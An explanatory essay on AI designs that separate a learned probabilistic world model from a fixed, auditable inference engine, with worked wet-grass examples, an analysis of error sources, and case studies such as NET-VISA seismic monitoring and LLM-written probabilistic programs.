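# AI systems that pair a learned world model with an explicit, auditable inference engine

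## Learned world models and fixed inference algorithms

Some proposed AI systems use two separate parts to answer questions. Through training, the system learns a *world model*, which describes how things in some domain depend on each other. A fixed algorithm, called the *inference engine*, computes each answer from this model and is written as ordinary code that a person can read. Most AI systems in use today have no such division. A large language model is a single trained network that uses the same billions of numbers to hold information about the world and to produce replies.

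Interest in separating the learned world model from the inference algorithm comes largely from questions whose answers nobody can check today, such as whether a new drug will cause harm in twenty years or whether an action that another AI system proposes is safe. Any trust in these answers has to rest on how the system reached them. A readable algorithm that runs the same way on every question seems like a good basis for that trust. Judging whether it is requires a little probability theory, and a small example covers most of it.

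### The wet-grass model

Here, "world model" means a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every complete combination of values that a set of variables can take. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, find that reinforcement learning researchers use the term instead for a learned account of how a situation changes when an agent acts, while computer vision researchers often mean a generator of video or 3D scenes.

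Take a lawn. It rains on 20% of mornings and a sprinkler runs on 10%, independently of the rain. If either has happened, the grass is wet with probability 0.9. If neither has, there is still a 0.01 chance of wet grass, from dew perhaps. That makes three yes-or-no variables and eight possible mornings:

| | Grass wet | Grass dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.0180 | 0.0020 |
| Rain only | 0.1620 | 0.0180 |
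| Sprinkler only | 0.0720 | 0.0080 |
| Neither | 0.0072 | 0.7128 |
| Total | 0.2592 | 0.7408 |

Each cell in the table is the product of three probabilities. For example, the cell for rain, no sprinkler and wet grass is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162. The whole table therefore follows from four numbers, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.01, and the assumption that rain and sprinkler are independent. Those four numbers are the learned part of this world model, and someone could get them by counting mornings recorded in a diary.

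A *query* is a question such as "how probable is y, given x?", written P(y | x). *Conditioning* answers it by discarding every combination that contradicts x and rescaling the rest to sum to one. In the table, this means adding up the cells where x and y both hold and dividing by the sum of the cells where x holds.

With no evidence, the probability of wet grass is the total of the first column, 0.2592. If somebody sees that the grass is wet, only the first column remains possible. Rain accounts for 0.018 + 0.162 = 0.18 of it, so P(rain | wet) = 0.18 / 0.2592 = 0.694. The sprinkler accounts for 0.018 + 0.072 = 0.09, so P(sprinkler | wet) = 0.347. (The two add up to more than one because both can happen together.) If a neighbour then mentions that it rained, two cells are left, 0.018 and 0.162, and the probability of the sprinkler drops to 0.018 / 0.18 = 0.1, the same as before anyone saw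 the grass. When it rains, the grass has a 0.9 chance of being wet whether or not the sprinkler was on, so once rain is certain, wet grass gives no further information about the sprinkler.

The same add-and-divide procedure produced all four answers, and nobody had to write a rule for lowering the probability that the sprinkler was on. The procedure can answer any other query about the lawn too. There are 27 queries if we count only those about one variable, with each of the other two observed true, observed false or not observed. Counted the same way, a model with twenty yes-or-no variables has about 23 billion.

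The engine can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer if a learned probability is wrong. If the sprinkler actually runs on half of all mornings, the correct value of P(rain | wet) is 0.331, not the 0.694 the engine computed. Correcting the learned probability for the sprinkler updates every answer that depends on it and requires no change to the engine.

### Latent variables and probabilistic programs

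Somebody who inspects the grass every day but never sees the weather has to treat rain as a *latent variable*, a quantity in the model that nobody observes directly. Most interesting queries are about latent variables, such as the disease behind the symptoms or the intention behind an action. The *posterior* is the distribution over the unknowns after conditioning on the evidence. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) works through a standard case, a coin whose flips are visible but whose bias is latent. If every bias towards heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the probability that the bias exceeds 0.7 is 0.3. After one flip comes up heads, that probability is 0.51. Because the bias can take any value in a continuous range, no finite table can list the cases, and the sum in the lawn example becomes an integral.

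A *probabilistic program* is ordinary code that can also draw values at random and condition on data. It can express models too large or too irregular for a table. For the lawn, the program would draw values for rain and then the sprinkler, draw the state of the grass from those two, and condition on the grass being wet. Van de Meent and colleagues give a richer example, a program that generates Captchas, the distorted strings that websites use to keep out bots. The program picks a string at random, renders it as an image and adds noise. Conditioning it on a real Captcha gives a posterior over the strings that could have produced the image. In one case, noise made a B and an R indistinguishable, and the posterior reflected the ambiguity. Either a person or a language model can write such a program. If a language model writes it, the code itself is a learned component.

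### Exact, sampled and amortised answers

Summing over the lawn table is *exact inference*, meaning that the engine returns the model's own answer, with no error beyond rounding. This becomes difficult when there are many cases to sum. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses wet grass as an example. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but finding the probability of rain given wet grass means summing over every alternative cause, including snow, sleet, sprinklers and all their combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of causes. Even a six-character Captcha of digits and case-sensitive letters has about 57 billion possible strings.

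*Sampled inference* replaces the full sum with random draws. If we simulate 10,000 mornings on the lawn, about 2,600 will have wet grass. The share of those with rain will typically be within about 0.01 of the true 0.694, and more draws bring it closer. This simple version discards every draw that contradicts the evidence, which makes it unworkable when the evidence is as specific as a particular image. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) avoids this waste by taking a random walk through the model's possible states that, in the long run, visits each state in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk has to stop at some point, so it only approximates those proportions. It also has to start again for every new set of data, as *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), on models of human decision times, points out.

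*Amortised inference* does most of its computation in advance. Developers simulate many cases from the model and train a neural network to go from the data to the posterior, then get each answer from a quick pass through the network. In *From Mice to Trains* (2026), MCMC took 33 minutes to process 500 test graphs on a toy problem with three unknowns, or about four seconds each. Training the network took 38 minutes, after which it handled any new graph in under a second. On those figures, the network saves time overall somewhere past 575 graphs. *Posterior SBC* (2025) notes that amortised inference has no counterpart to the convergence diagnostics of MCMC, which look for signs that a walk has stopped too early. Trained networks also generalise poorly to models or study designs outside their training, though this is improving. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for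 Posterior Inference*, trained a single network to handle many models by including a description of the model in its input. Its answers come as bell curves, which cannot represent a posterior with two separate peaks.

### Three designs

The most familiar design is a network that maps questions straight to answers. Trained on enough questions about the lawn, it might get all 27 nearly right, but nothing in the design forces its answers to be consistent. The network could return 0.2 for rain, 0.9 for wet grass given rain, 0.2 for wet grass and 0.7 for rain given wet grass. Each answer looks reasonable, but no joint distribution can produce all four, because the first two imply a probability of 0.18 for rain and wet grass together, and the last two imply 0.14.

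In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (2023), the deep-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Edward Hu attributed the unreliability of language models to this lack of separation. They argued that world modeling and inference have opposite needs. A world model should be compact, because real data are limited and a simple description carries over better to new situations, whereas inference benefits from a large network. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but playing at champion level takes a very large network. A single network that has to do both can easily end up with a needlessly complicated model of the world.

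Bengio and Hu proposed learning the world model and the inference machine separately, with a large neural network computing each answer. The world model can generate unlimited practice questions, so the inference network can grow as large as the budget allows without overfitting a fixed stock of real data. They considered MCMC for inference but rejected it because it needs too much computation at the moment of answering. Scientist AI, the safety proposal that grew out of this line of work, also uses a neural network for inference. Its predictor, as described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is a trained network that can optionally average over explanations proposed by a second learned component.

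A system can instead keep the learned world model and compute its answers with a fixed engine. Training doesn't change the engine, so its steps stay the same when the world model learns something new, and an engineer can read them. An exact engine's answers are consistent with each other because they all come from one joint distribution, while a sampler's are consistent up to sampling error. The engine is slower, however, because it starts each query from scratch, where a trained network would need only a fraction of a second. A builder is mostly choosing between more computation per query and a second trained network whose errors nobody can find by reading it.

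### Where the separation comes from

Bengio and Hu called the separation of knowledge from inference an "old idea". In *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, Darwiche traces it to a proposal that John McCarthy made shortly after the term "artificial intelligence" appeared. McCarthy wanted a knowledge base of logical statements that would change from one application to the next, and a fixed, general reasoner that would work by deduction. Logic handled exceptions badly, such as birds that can't fly, but the separation did not depend on logic and remained in use.

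The expert systems of the early 1980s kept the knowledge base separate from the inference engine, and their builders disagreed about how to represent uncertainty. One influential approach attached "certainty factors" to rules and combined them in ways that a prominent statistician dismissed as "ad hoc quantitative mumbo-jumbo", according to *The BUGS project* (Lunn, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009). Probability theory was the principled alternative, but it seemed to require a probability for every combination of values, and thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl did much to establish during that decade, avoid this by storing only how each variable depends on its direct causes and multiplying those probabilities together. BUGS, which statisticians in Cambridge began in 1989, made this approach available as general software.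 A user described a model in a small declarative language, and the program ran MCMC on it. Probabilistic programming languages later extended this to models written as almost arbitrary code.

AI safety researchers took up the idea because testing alone gives little reason to trust a system that will face questions unlike the test questions. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a multiplier that works by looking up stored facts of unknown origin. Worden argues that even after it passes 120 tests, its owner has no grounds for trusting it on the next multiplication. People trust a pocket calculator because a short theory of how it works covers every pair of numbers. Worden overstates the point a little, because if the 120 tests were a random sample, passing them all would put the failure rate on similar problems below about 2.5%, with 95% confidence. But it would establish almost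 nothing about other kinds of problems, and the questions that matter most for safety are often unlike the test questions.

The best models of complicated systems often exist only as large bodies of informal code. In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, davidad and Lynch (2023) consider such code a poor basis for confidence on untested inputs. They want every model to have a precise mathematical meaning, even when exact computation is infeasible, so that fast approximations can be compared with a definite right answer. A model defined as a joint distribution meets this requirement.

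Worden would go further and build the world model out of symbolic AI or conventional software, with no neural networks in it. A system with a fixed engine and a neural world model meets only part of that requirement, because the numbers the engine uses still come from training.

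## The claim that one algorithm is equally reliable on every question

Questions whose answers nobody can check, or *uncheckable questions*, cause problems from training onwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers cannot give direct feedback on answers about variables hidden from them. An uncheckable question can become checkable later. Before Johann Gottfried Galle found Neptune through a telescope in September 1846, anyone who trusted astronomers' calculation of its position had to trust their method. Galle found the planet about one degree from the calculated position.

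Supporters of explicit engines want to offer the same kind of trust. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who hopes to build general-purpose AI from probabilistic programs, describes the goal as "well-founded" AI in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Russell means that people can understand rigorously how the system works, what it knows and what it will do. For a system with a fixed engine, the case for trusting uncheckable answers goes like this:

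1. The engine runs the same code on every query.
2. A proof covers that code. For every world model and every query, it returns the probability that the model implies.
3. On checkable questions, the system's answers have turned out to be accurate.
4. So its answers to uncheckable questions should be about as accurate, because the same proven code produces them.

The step from 3 to 4 has a respectable precedent in Galileo, who persuaded people to trust what the telescope showed in the heavens by first pointing it at buildings and ships, where they could check. In *Real Realism*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher developed this "Galilean strategy" into a general defence of belief in unobservable things. *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (Magnus 2003) accepts that the strategy supports belief in many unobservable things but denies that it allows an inference from success to truth. A record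 of correct answers supports trust in the unchecked cases only if something connects the two. In the argument above, the shared code is supposed to be that connection.

### Stored products and a known algorithm

The strongest form of the argument uses Worden's multiplier, the device that looks up stored products of unknown origin and passes 120 tests. If it handles three-digit numbers, there are 810,000 ordered pairs, so 120 tests cover about one entry in 6,750, and nothing connects one entry to the next. A table with a single wrong entry would pass 120 random tests more than 99.9% of the time. Worden adds that Bayesian updating does not solve the problem. The prior probability that such a complicated table is entirely correct is unknown and might be extremely small, so passing more tests need not bring the posterior probability close to one.

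Now suppose the device does long multiplication instead, which provably works for every pair of whole numbers. The tests only have to establish that the device follows the procedure, and a few are enough because every product relies on the same few steps. A fault in the carrying step, for example, would make most three-digit products wrong and show up almost at once. Worden sees this as ordinary engineering practice. A steam locomotive is a complicated machine, but it very rarely leaves the rails, so its safety case doesn't have to cover how it would behave in a field or on a beach.

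Worden concludes that neural networks lack this kind of theory, whether they serve as the world model or as the engine. A complete description of a network is a list of billions of connection weights, and the only way to predict its output from that list is to run the network on the input. The near-term plans for Scientist AI use networks for both the world model and the engine, so by this standard neither part has a usable theory. As a partial remedy, Worden suggests that a network could propose answers and conventional code recompute them by averaging over random draws, because verifying a probabilistic inference is easier than producing one.

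The claim about networks is a little too strong. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) lists several tools that prove properties of a single network for inputs within stated bounds. However, those guarantees do not extend to systems of several networks, and a question unlike anything in training may fall outside the bounds.

The multiplier example also poses a problem for people who use it to defend fixed engines. The engine resembles long multiplication, but the learned world model resembles a table of stored products. Its entries came from training, and one correct entry is little evidence that the next is correct. Writing the world model as readable probability tables, as Worden would prefer, doesn't remove the problem. Anyone can read in the table that the grass is wet on 1% of mornings with no rain and no sprinkler, but that doesn't establish that the figure is true. If the combined system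 passes 120 tests, it has run the algorithm 120 times but used only the entries those questions required.

### Four sources of error

The error in an answer is the sum of four differences. The first is between the true answer to the question asked and the true answer to the formal query the engine received. Each later difference starts where the previous one ended, and the last ends at the system's output. The differences can be positive or negative, so two large errors can cancel and produce a correct answer by luck.

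| Error | The difference it measures | When a fixed engine makes it uniform across queries |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | True answer to the question asked, against true answer to the formal query | Never by itself, because the error arises before the engine starts |
| Model | True answer to the query, against the world model's answer | Only if the model is right about everything the queries depend on |
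| Inference | World model's answer, against the result of the algorithm run as designed | If inference is exact |
| Implementation | Result of the algorithm run as designed, against the output of the actual code | If a proof covers the code that actually runs |

The lawn example in the previous section may contain a translation error. A neighbour mentioned that it had rained, and the query treated rain as a fact, which put the probability of the sprinkler at 0.1. Suppose the neighbour always reports rain when there is some, but also reports it on one in ten mornings without any. Given wet grass and the neighbour's report, the correct probability is then 0.134. The engine's calculation was correct, but the query was slightly different from the question it was meant to represent. In their 2026 design for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues try to prevent the same confusion in training data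 by recording "someone claimed x" separately from x. So far they have specified only the requirements for this step, not a completed algorithm.

The argument is strongest for inference error. An exact engine has almost none on any query it can finish. However, many realistic models are too large for exact inference, and a sampler's error depends on the query.

Implementation errors can affect some queries and not others, even when all queries share the same code, because different queries can use different parts of it. A bug in the branch that handles variables with two causes could corrupt P(rain | wet) and leave P(rain) untouched. A correctness proof that covers the running code rules out such errors for all queries.

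Engineers who run physical simulations divide the work in a similar way. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, separates *code verification*, which establishes that a program solves the stated equations correctly, from *solution verification*, which measures the numerical error in one specific run. It recommends repeating the code tests after each major release of the solver. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* adds *validation*, which checks whether the model accurately represents its real-world application. A proven engine needs no further code verification, and exact inference leaves almost no numerical error to measure, but neither helps validate the learned world model.

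### One wrong number on the lawn

Suppose the model learned a probability of 0.05 for wet grass with neither rain nor sprinkler, when the true value is 0.01. Every other number is right, and the engine sums the table exactly.

P(wet | rain) is still exactly 0.9, because the wrong number applies only when it hasn't rained. To compute P(rain | wet), the engine has to add up the probabilities of every way the grass could have become wet. The cell for wet grass with neither cause should be 0.72 × 0.01 = 0.0072, but is now 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.036. That raises the total for wet grass from 0.2592 to 0.288, and P(rain | wet) falls from 0.694 to 0.18 / 0.288 = 0.625.

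| Query | Correct answer | Engine's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wet, given rain | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Sprinkler, given rain and wet grass | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Rain, given wet grass | 0.694 | 0.625 |
| Wet, given no rain | 0.099 | 0.135 |
| Wet, given neither rain nor sprinkler | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Of the 27 queries about the lawn, 15 come out exactly right and 12 come out wrong. An inspector who could check answers only on rainy mornings would give the system a perfect score however long the inspection lasted, because all six queries that take rain as given are among the 15. By the argument that one algorithm is equally reliable on every question, the inspector would then trust P(rain | wet) just as much, because the same proven code computes it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in models that predict the effects of actions. Two situations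 can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

The argument fails because "correct" changes meaning between premise 2 and the conclusion. The proof shows that the engine's answers agree with the world model, but a user wants answers that agree with the world. Bengio and colleagues included the necessary qualifier in 2025, writing that each query has a unique correct probability "according to the world model".

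Premise 2 also weakens the evidence in premise 3. If there is already a proof that the engine is correct, good results on checkable questions can add little confidence in it. They are evidence about the translation and the learned numbers, which differ from one question to another.

In *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, Chan and Darwiche (2011) proved a limit on how much one wrong number can change an answer. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). If someone changes one probability of a yes-or-no variable in a Bayesian network, the odds of any answer change by at most the same factor as the odds of that probability. Going from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the odds by 5.2. The odds for the last query in the table change by this full factor, those for P(rain | wet) by a factor of 1.36, and those for P(wet | rain) not at all. The bound is loose. Given the correct answer of 0.694, it allows any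 value of P(rain | wet) between 0.30 and 0.92, and the factors can multiply when several numbers are wrong.

Good results do carry over between questions that depend on the same learned numbers, and so do bad ones. If a count shows that 9.9% of rainless mornings are wet, where the model predicts 13.5%, there is good reason to doubt its P(rain | wet) as well. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues formally require a version of this link. Every variable about the future must share its causal mechanism with some variable about the past, so that past data constrain the prediction. For unobservable statements, however, they claim only that the system's probability approaches the ideal Bayesian posterior, and they accept that this posterior can be mistaken if the model is misspecified or the data are insufficient. Experiments are needed to show how far accuracy carries over in practice.

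### Whether a localised fault is easier to repair

Someone who accepts all of this can still prefer the design. If the engine is proven correct, inference is exact and the query captures what the user meant, a wrong answer must come from the world model. An engineer who finds the 0.05 in that model and changes it to 0.01 corrects all 12 wrong answers without changing the other 15. A network that maps questions directly to answers may have no single number that an engineer could change to get the same result.

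Software for this kind of repair has long existed. Chan and Darwiche describe a tool called SamIam, in which a user states what an answer should be and gets every change to a single parameter that would produce it. Finding these changes takes about as much computation as a simple query. In one test, a network for fire alarms gave a 0.25 probability of fire when there was smoke but no report of people leaving the building. Chan and Darwiche thought it should be at least 0.5, and SamIam found five possible changes. They dismissed three as implausible, including one that raised the probability of someone tampering with the alarm from 0.02 to 0.8. That left either raising the probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03 or lowering the probability of smoke without fire from 0.01 to 0.003.

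Both repairs produce the desired answer, but they give different answers to other questions. The first makes smoke on an ordinary day about three times as likely as the second does. Someone has to use other knowledge to choose between them. The procedure also starts from a judgement about the right answer, which is missing when the question is uncheckable.

Choosing the wrong repair can make a later, correct repair harmful. Suppose an engineer notices that the faulty lawn model gives 0.625 for P(rain | wet) and raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.254 to compensate. The model now gives the correct answer, 0.694, but only because two errors cancel. If a colleague later finds the original mistake and changes 0.05 back to 0.01, the answer rises to 0.756.

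Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found the same effect in a working image-captioning system. One component detected objects, a second wrote candidate captions and a third chose the best. The researchers paid people to correct each component's output, which improved the final captions by 18%, 3% and 27% respectively. The system's designers had wrongly expected the first component to matter more than the third. In one case, removing a computer that the detector had wrongly listed made the caption worse, because the second component assigned too low a probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and wrote about a person instead. All three components were learned. A proven engine cannot develop compensating faults of this kind, so they can arise in fewer places in the fixed design, but the learned parts of a world model can still compensate for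 each other.

Some methods look for faults without needing the right answers. Chowdhury and D'Souza change a system's input in ways that should have a predictable effect, such as adding fog to a photograph, and check whether each component's output changes as it should. They then count how often each component breaks its rules when the whole system fails, because blaming the first component to fail can be misleading. For a system with an explicit engine, this could catch a translator that turns two wordings of one question into different queries. It is much less useful for finding a wrong number in the world model. In the lawn example, the answers obey every law of probability whether the model contains 0.05 or 0.01. A network trained end to end might contradict itself, which would reveal the fault.

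The reply is strongest where people can check the learned numbers. Even if nobody can check P(rain | wet), someone with a diary of the weather and the sprinkler can count the mornings that had neither rain nor sprinkler and see how often the grass was wet. But if rain is latent, the diary doesn't record it, and training can only choose numbers that fit the observations of the grass. If the sprinkler runs on 10% of mornings, a model with rain on 20% of mornings and the correct 0.01 probability of wet grass when there is neither rain nor sprinkler predicts wet grass 25.92% of the time. A model with rain on 16.2% of mornings and a mistaken 0.05 for the same probability predicts the same rate. The first model puts P(rain | wet) at 0.694 and the second at 0.564, but an engineer who observes only the grass can't tell which model to repair.

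## Deciding which parts are learned and which are fixed

The two lawn models that an engineer could not tell apart had the same *structure*, meaning the same variables with the same dependencies between them, but different numbers. A person chose that structure, giving rain and sprinklers their own variables and using a single number for every other cause of wet grass. The builder of a real system has to decide how much of this work to leave to training. The options range from systems where experts write down the physics and training only adjusts the numbers to systems where a language model creates the variables after it has read the question.

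### Experts write the structure and data set the numbers

A data centre in Vienna collects recordings from sensors around the world to enforce the treaty that bans nuclear tests. Its software searches each station's recording for *detections*, moments when the signal jumps above its recent level. Many are noise, and most of the rest come from earthquakes. The hard step is working out which detections at which stations came from the same event. Since 2001 a program called Global Association has done this by trying combinations of detections at every point of a grid that covers the Earth. In 2009 the treaty organisation and machine learning researchers began work on an alternative, NET-VISA, which treats the task as probabilistic inference.

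NET-VISA's world model describes how events, each with a location, depth, time and magnitude, produce detections. For each station, the model gives the probability of detecting each kind of wave from an event, and a distribution for the wave's arrival time, direction and strength. It also accounts for false detections and for the trailing vibrations that follow an earlier wave. Seismologists wrote this structure, including standard tables of how long waves take to travel through the Earth. Most of the numbers for seismic waves are estimated from data. Every week the software uses the last 60 days of analyst-confirmed events to re-estimate how far real arrivals differ from the predicted times and directions.

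The engine then searches for the set of events that best explains the detections. It proposes an event from a single detection, moves detections between events, and tries 100 random adjustments to an event's place, time and magnitude, keeping the best. It deletes any event that explains its detections no better than noise would. The result is one good explanation, with a score for each event, rather than a posterior over all possible explanations. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best explanation, so even this carefully specified system has some inference error.

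Every variable in the model is a physical quantity, so an auditor can ask precise questions. One worry is that the model assigns a higher probability to events where earthquakes have happened before, although a secret test might take place somewhere with few earthquakes. The auditor can easily look up the size of this effect. North Korea's 2013 test scored 821.5, of which its location contributed −12.7. Across all the events NET-VISA found in that year's data, location contributed between −4.4 and −23.8. Even the least likely location therefore makes little difference when many stations detect the event, though it would matter more for a small explosion that only a few stations detect.

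NET-VISA's developers reported that it missed about 60% fewer events than Global Association, and later figures from routine operation are similar. Between July 2018 and July 2019, when both programs worked from the same detections, Global Association missed 30% of the events in the analysts' final bulletin and NET-VISA missed 14%. Many of the events on each program's list matched nothing in the bulletin (56% for Global Association and 53% for NET-VISA). The bulletin is an imperfect standard for comparison, because analysts build it by correcting Global Association's list and NET-VISA learns from the analysts. But on a separate set of 2013 events whose locations seismologists knew to within 5 km, NET-VISA found more events than either Global Association or the analysts.

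NET-VISA has still not replaced the older program, Global Association. Since January 2018 analysts have reviewed Global Association's list first and then looked at the extra events that NET-VISA proposes. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA in the IDC*, found that this added about 4.6% to the number of events in the analysts' bulletin. In June 2023 the data centre was still developing NET-VISA toward full operational use, according to *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023). One obstacle is that some of NET-VISA's events don't meet the centre's formal event criteria, and *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023) reports that enforcing the criteria lowers its performance. *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*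 also found NET-VISA better overall but noted that it misses some events that Global Association finds.

An expert-written structure is slow to build and covers only what its experts put in. NET-VISA took about seven years to reach operations, including time spent adding underwater sound and infrasound. A follow-on called SIGVISA needed a new world model, one that models the raw waveforms instead of the detections. In tests, SIGVISA found more events at the same precision and cut the average location error by three quarters, according to *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017).

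### Neural networks supply probabilities to a logic program

Experts can write equations for seismic waves, but not a useful formula for the probability that a particular image shows a 3. DeepProbLog, a system from 2018, extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts hold with stated probabilities and logical rules derive consequences from them. It lets a neural network supply the probabilities of some facts, such as which digit an image shows, and keeps the rest as readable rules.

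The standard example is adding two handwritten digits. An engineer writes one rule: the sum is Z if the first digit is X, the second is Y and X + Y = Z. Suppose a neural network gives the first image a 0.7 chance of being a 3 and a 0.3 chance of being a 2, and gives the second a 0.6 chance of being a 5 and a 0.4 chance of being a 6. The engine finds all the digit pairs that sum to 8 and adds their probabilities. There are two, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6, so the probability that the sum is 8 is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

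Because the engine only adds and multiplies, it can also calculate how much the answer would change if the network changed one of its probabilities. If the true sum is 8, raising the probability that the first image is a 3 raises the probability of 8 by 0.6 times as much. For a 2, the factor is 0.4. Training uses these factors to adjust the network, so the network can learn to read digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sums.

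An auditor can read the rule and check the sum, but can't see why the network chose 0.7. The network can also misread digits in ways that still produce the correct sum. Later systems keep the same division of labour, with an engineer writing the rules and deciding which facts exist. DeepStochLog replaces the logic program with a probabilistic grammar, and Scallop can limit the calculation to the most probable derivations when there are too many to add up.

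### A language model writes a program for each question

A fixed list of facts is a serious limitation for everyday questions. Someone who predicts the winner of a tug-of-war may suddenly learn that one athlete has just had an energy drink, and no engineer can list every such possibility in advance. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, proposed that people deal with this by building a small mental model for each situation. They built a system that works the same way, which they call a Model Synthesis Architecture. It answers a question in four steps:

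1. A language model translates each observation and each question into a line of code. These lines mention variables, such as an athlete's strength, that no code defines yet.
2. The language model writes eight alternative descriptions of the relevant background knowledge in plain English, each with a list of which variable depends on which. It then scores the eight and keeps the best.
3. It turns that description into a probabilistic program. The system accepts the first program that runs and returns an answer.
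4. A standard engine runs the program, using the simple method from the lawn example that discards every random draw that contradicts the evidence.

An auditor can read the entire program, and the published excerpts show why that is useful. In one, an energy drink multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. In another, an athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a shoulder muscle in any match, and a pulled muscle multiplies strength in later matches by 0.7. The language model made these numbers up rather than estimating them from data, and they are plausible enough that a reader might not ask where they came from.

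Reading the code can also reveal mistakes in logic. One story mentioned that a canoeist was new to the sport. The language model wrote in plain English that a newcomer makes less effort and is "probably less strong", but the code made "inexperienced" true exactly when both effort and strength were below certain thresholds. Once the engine conditions on this athlete being inexperienced, it correctly concludes from that definition that the athlete is weak with probability one, and no evidence about the athlete's victories can change its answer.

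Wong and colleagues tested the system on "Model Olympics", a set of short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story gives some match results and asks eight questions about how strong three athletes are, how hard they tried (or how well they shot) in one match, and who would win two new matches. In Experiment 1, 78 people read 18 stories between them, with the rules of each sport spelled out. In Experiment 2, 80 people read matching stories that left most of those details to common knowledge. In Experiment 3, 20 people judged all nine stories, each with an extra remark that another participant had made up, such as the one about the energy drink. They ran the system ten times on each story and compared it with the language model it uses, Llama-3.1-70B, answering on its own, either directly or after reasoning in words.

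The system's average answers generally matched people's about as well as one random half of the participants matched the other half. They were closer to people's answers than the language model's own were, especially in Experiment 3. The advantage was bigger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, perhaps because the language model had seen a well-known earlier study that used tug-of-war in its training. There was little difference for biathlon. In one canoe story, athlete A usually beats athlete C but loses once. People concluded that C was weak, but the language model on its own took the single upset as a sign that C was particularly strong.

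However, these experiments measured whether the system's answers resemble people's, and the stories have no true answers. For someone who wants correct answers, the results mainly show that the programs are sensible. The test was also less open-ended than it sounds, because the researchers chose the nine remarks in Experiment 3 from 81 and kept only those about a single athlete and a single new fact. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. A newer model would probably write better programs and also give better answers without them, but Wong and colleagues left that comparison to later work.

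The researchers reported that the language model relied heavily on the example programs in its prompt and rarely invented new kinds of variable. It couldn't represent an injury that affects only later matches until the researchers gave it a library of functions for the order of events. The programs also varied too little. When the canoe-racing stories left out the details, people's answers changed noticeably but the system's barely changed.

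Writing a new program for each question also weakens one of the main advantages of a fixed engine, the consistency of its answers. If two questions about the same athletes lead to two programs, Kay could be strong in one and weak in the other. Wong and colleagues accept this and claim only "local" coherence. The method can also require a lot of computation. If a story mentions a pulled muscle and the program gives that a 5% chance, the engine discards at least 95% of its samples. The researchers halved the number of samples in Experiment 3, from 1,000 to 500, because sampling took so long.

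### Averaging over many programs

A language model that writes one bad program will often write a better one if it tries again. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, asks for about a thousand programs and combines their answers. The user describes a problem in ordinary words, t, and supplies data, x. If z is the quantity that the user wants to know and m stands for a program, the combined answer is

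P(z | x, t) = Σₘ w(m) · P(z | x, m), where w(m) is proportional to P(m | t) · P(x | m).

Each program's answer therefore counts in proportion to the product of two probabilities. The first, P(m | t), is how likely the language model is to write that program from that description. The second, P(x | m), called the *marginal likelihood*, is the probability that the program gives to the actual data when its unknowns still have their starting distributions. The language model already writes programs with a higher P(m | t) more often, so the system only has to weight each program it receives by P(x | m).

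One of Domke's test problems shows the effect. A user has recorded 22 days of weather, with rain on 8 of them, including the last three, and wants to know if it will rain tomorrow. Consider two simple programs that a language model might write:

- The first treats every day as independent, with an unknown chance of rain that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It gives this exact record a probability of about 1 in 7.4 million and predicts rain tomorrow with probability 0.375.
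- The second assumes that each day repeats the previous day's weather with some unknown probability, again equally likely to be anything, and starts with an even chance of rain. Because 17 of the 21 changes of day brought no change in the weather, it gives the record a probability of about 1 in 263,000. Its prediction for tomorrow is 0.783.

The data are 28 times as probable under the second program, so it gets 28 times the weight. The weighted prediction is 0.77, while a plain average of the two would be 0.58. Domke's full run had 960 working programs and gave similar numbers, 0.793 with weighting and 0.573 without.

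The other four problems gave less clear results:

| Problem | Programs that ran | Effect of weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 960 of 1,024 | Changes the answer a lot; one program dominates |
| Bias of a coin, described in three ways | 848 to 989 of 1,024 | Many programs contribute, and the answers reflect the descriptions |
| A candidate's popularity, from polls | 568 of 1,024 | One program gets nearly all the weight, with little visible benefit |
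| Temperatures in several cities | 736 of 1,024 | No obvious benefit |
| Gold along a rod, 30 tests | 192 of 16,384 | Three programs get nearly all the weight |
| Gold along a rod, 150 tests | 71 of 16,384 | One program gets nearly all the weight, and the answer is clearly better |

When an answer is averaged over many programs, one program often supplies almost all of it, so averaging protects less against a single bad program than it seems to. An audit is then easier, because reading that program covers most of what matters, but the answer also depends on whether the language model happened to write a good program at all. Domke shows that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy can become very large if the language model rarely writes the programs that fit the data best.

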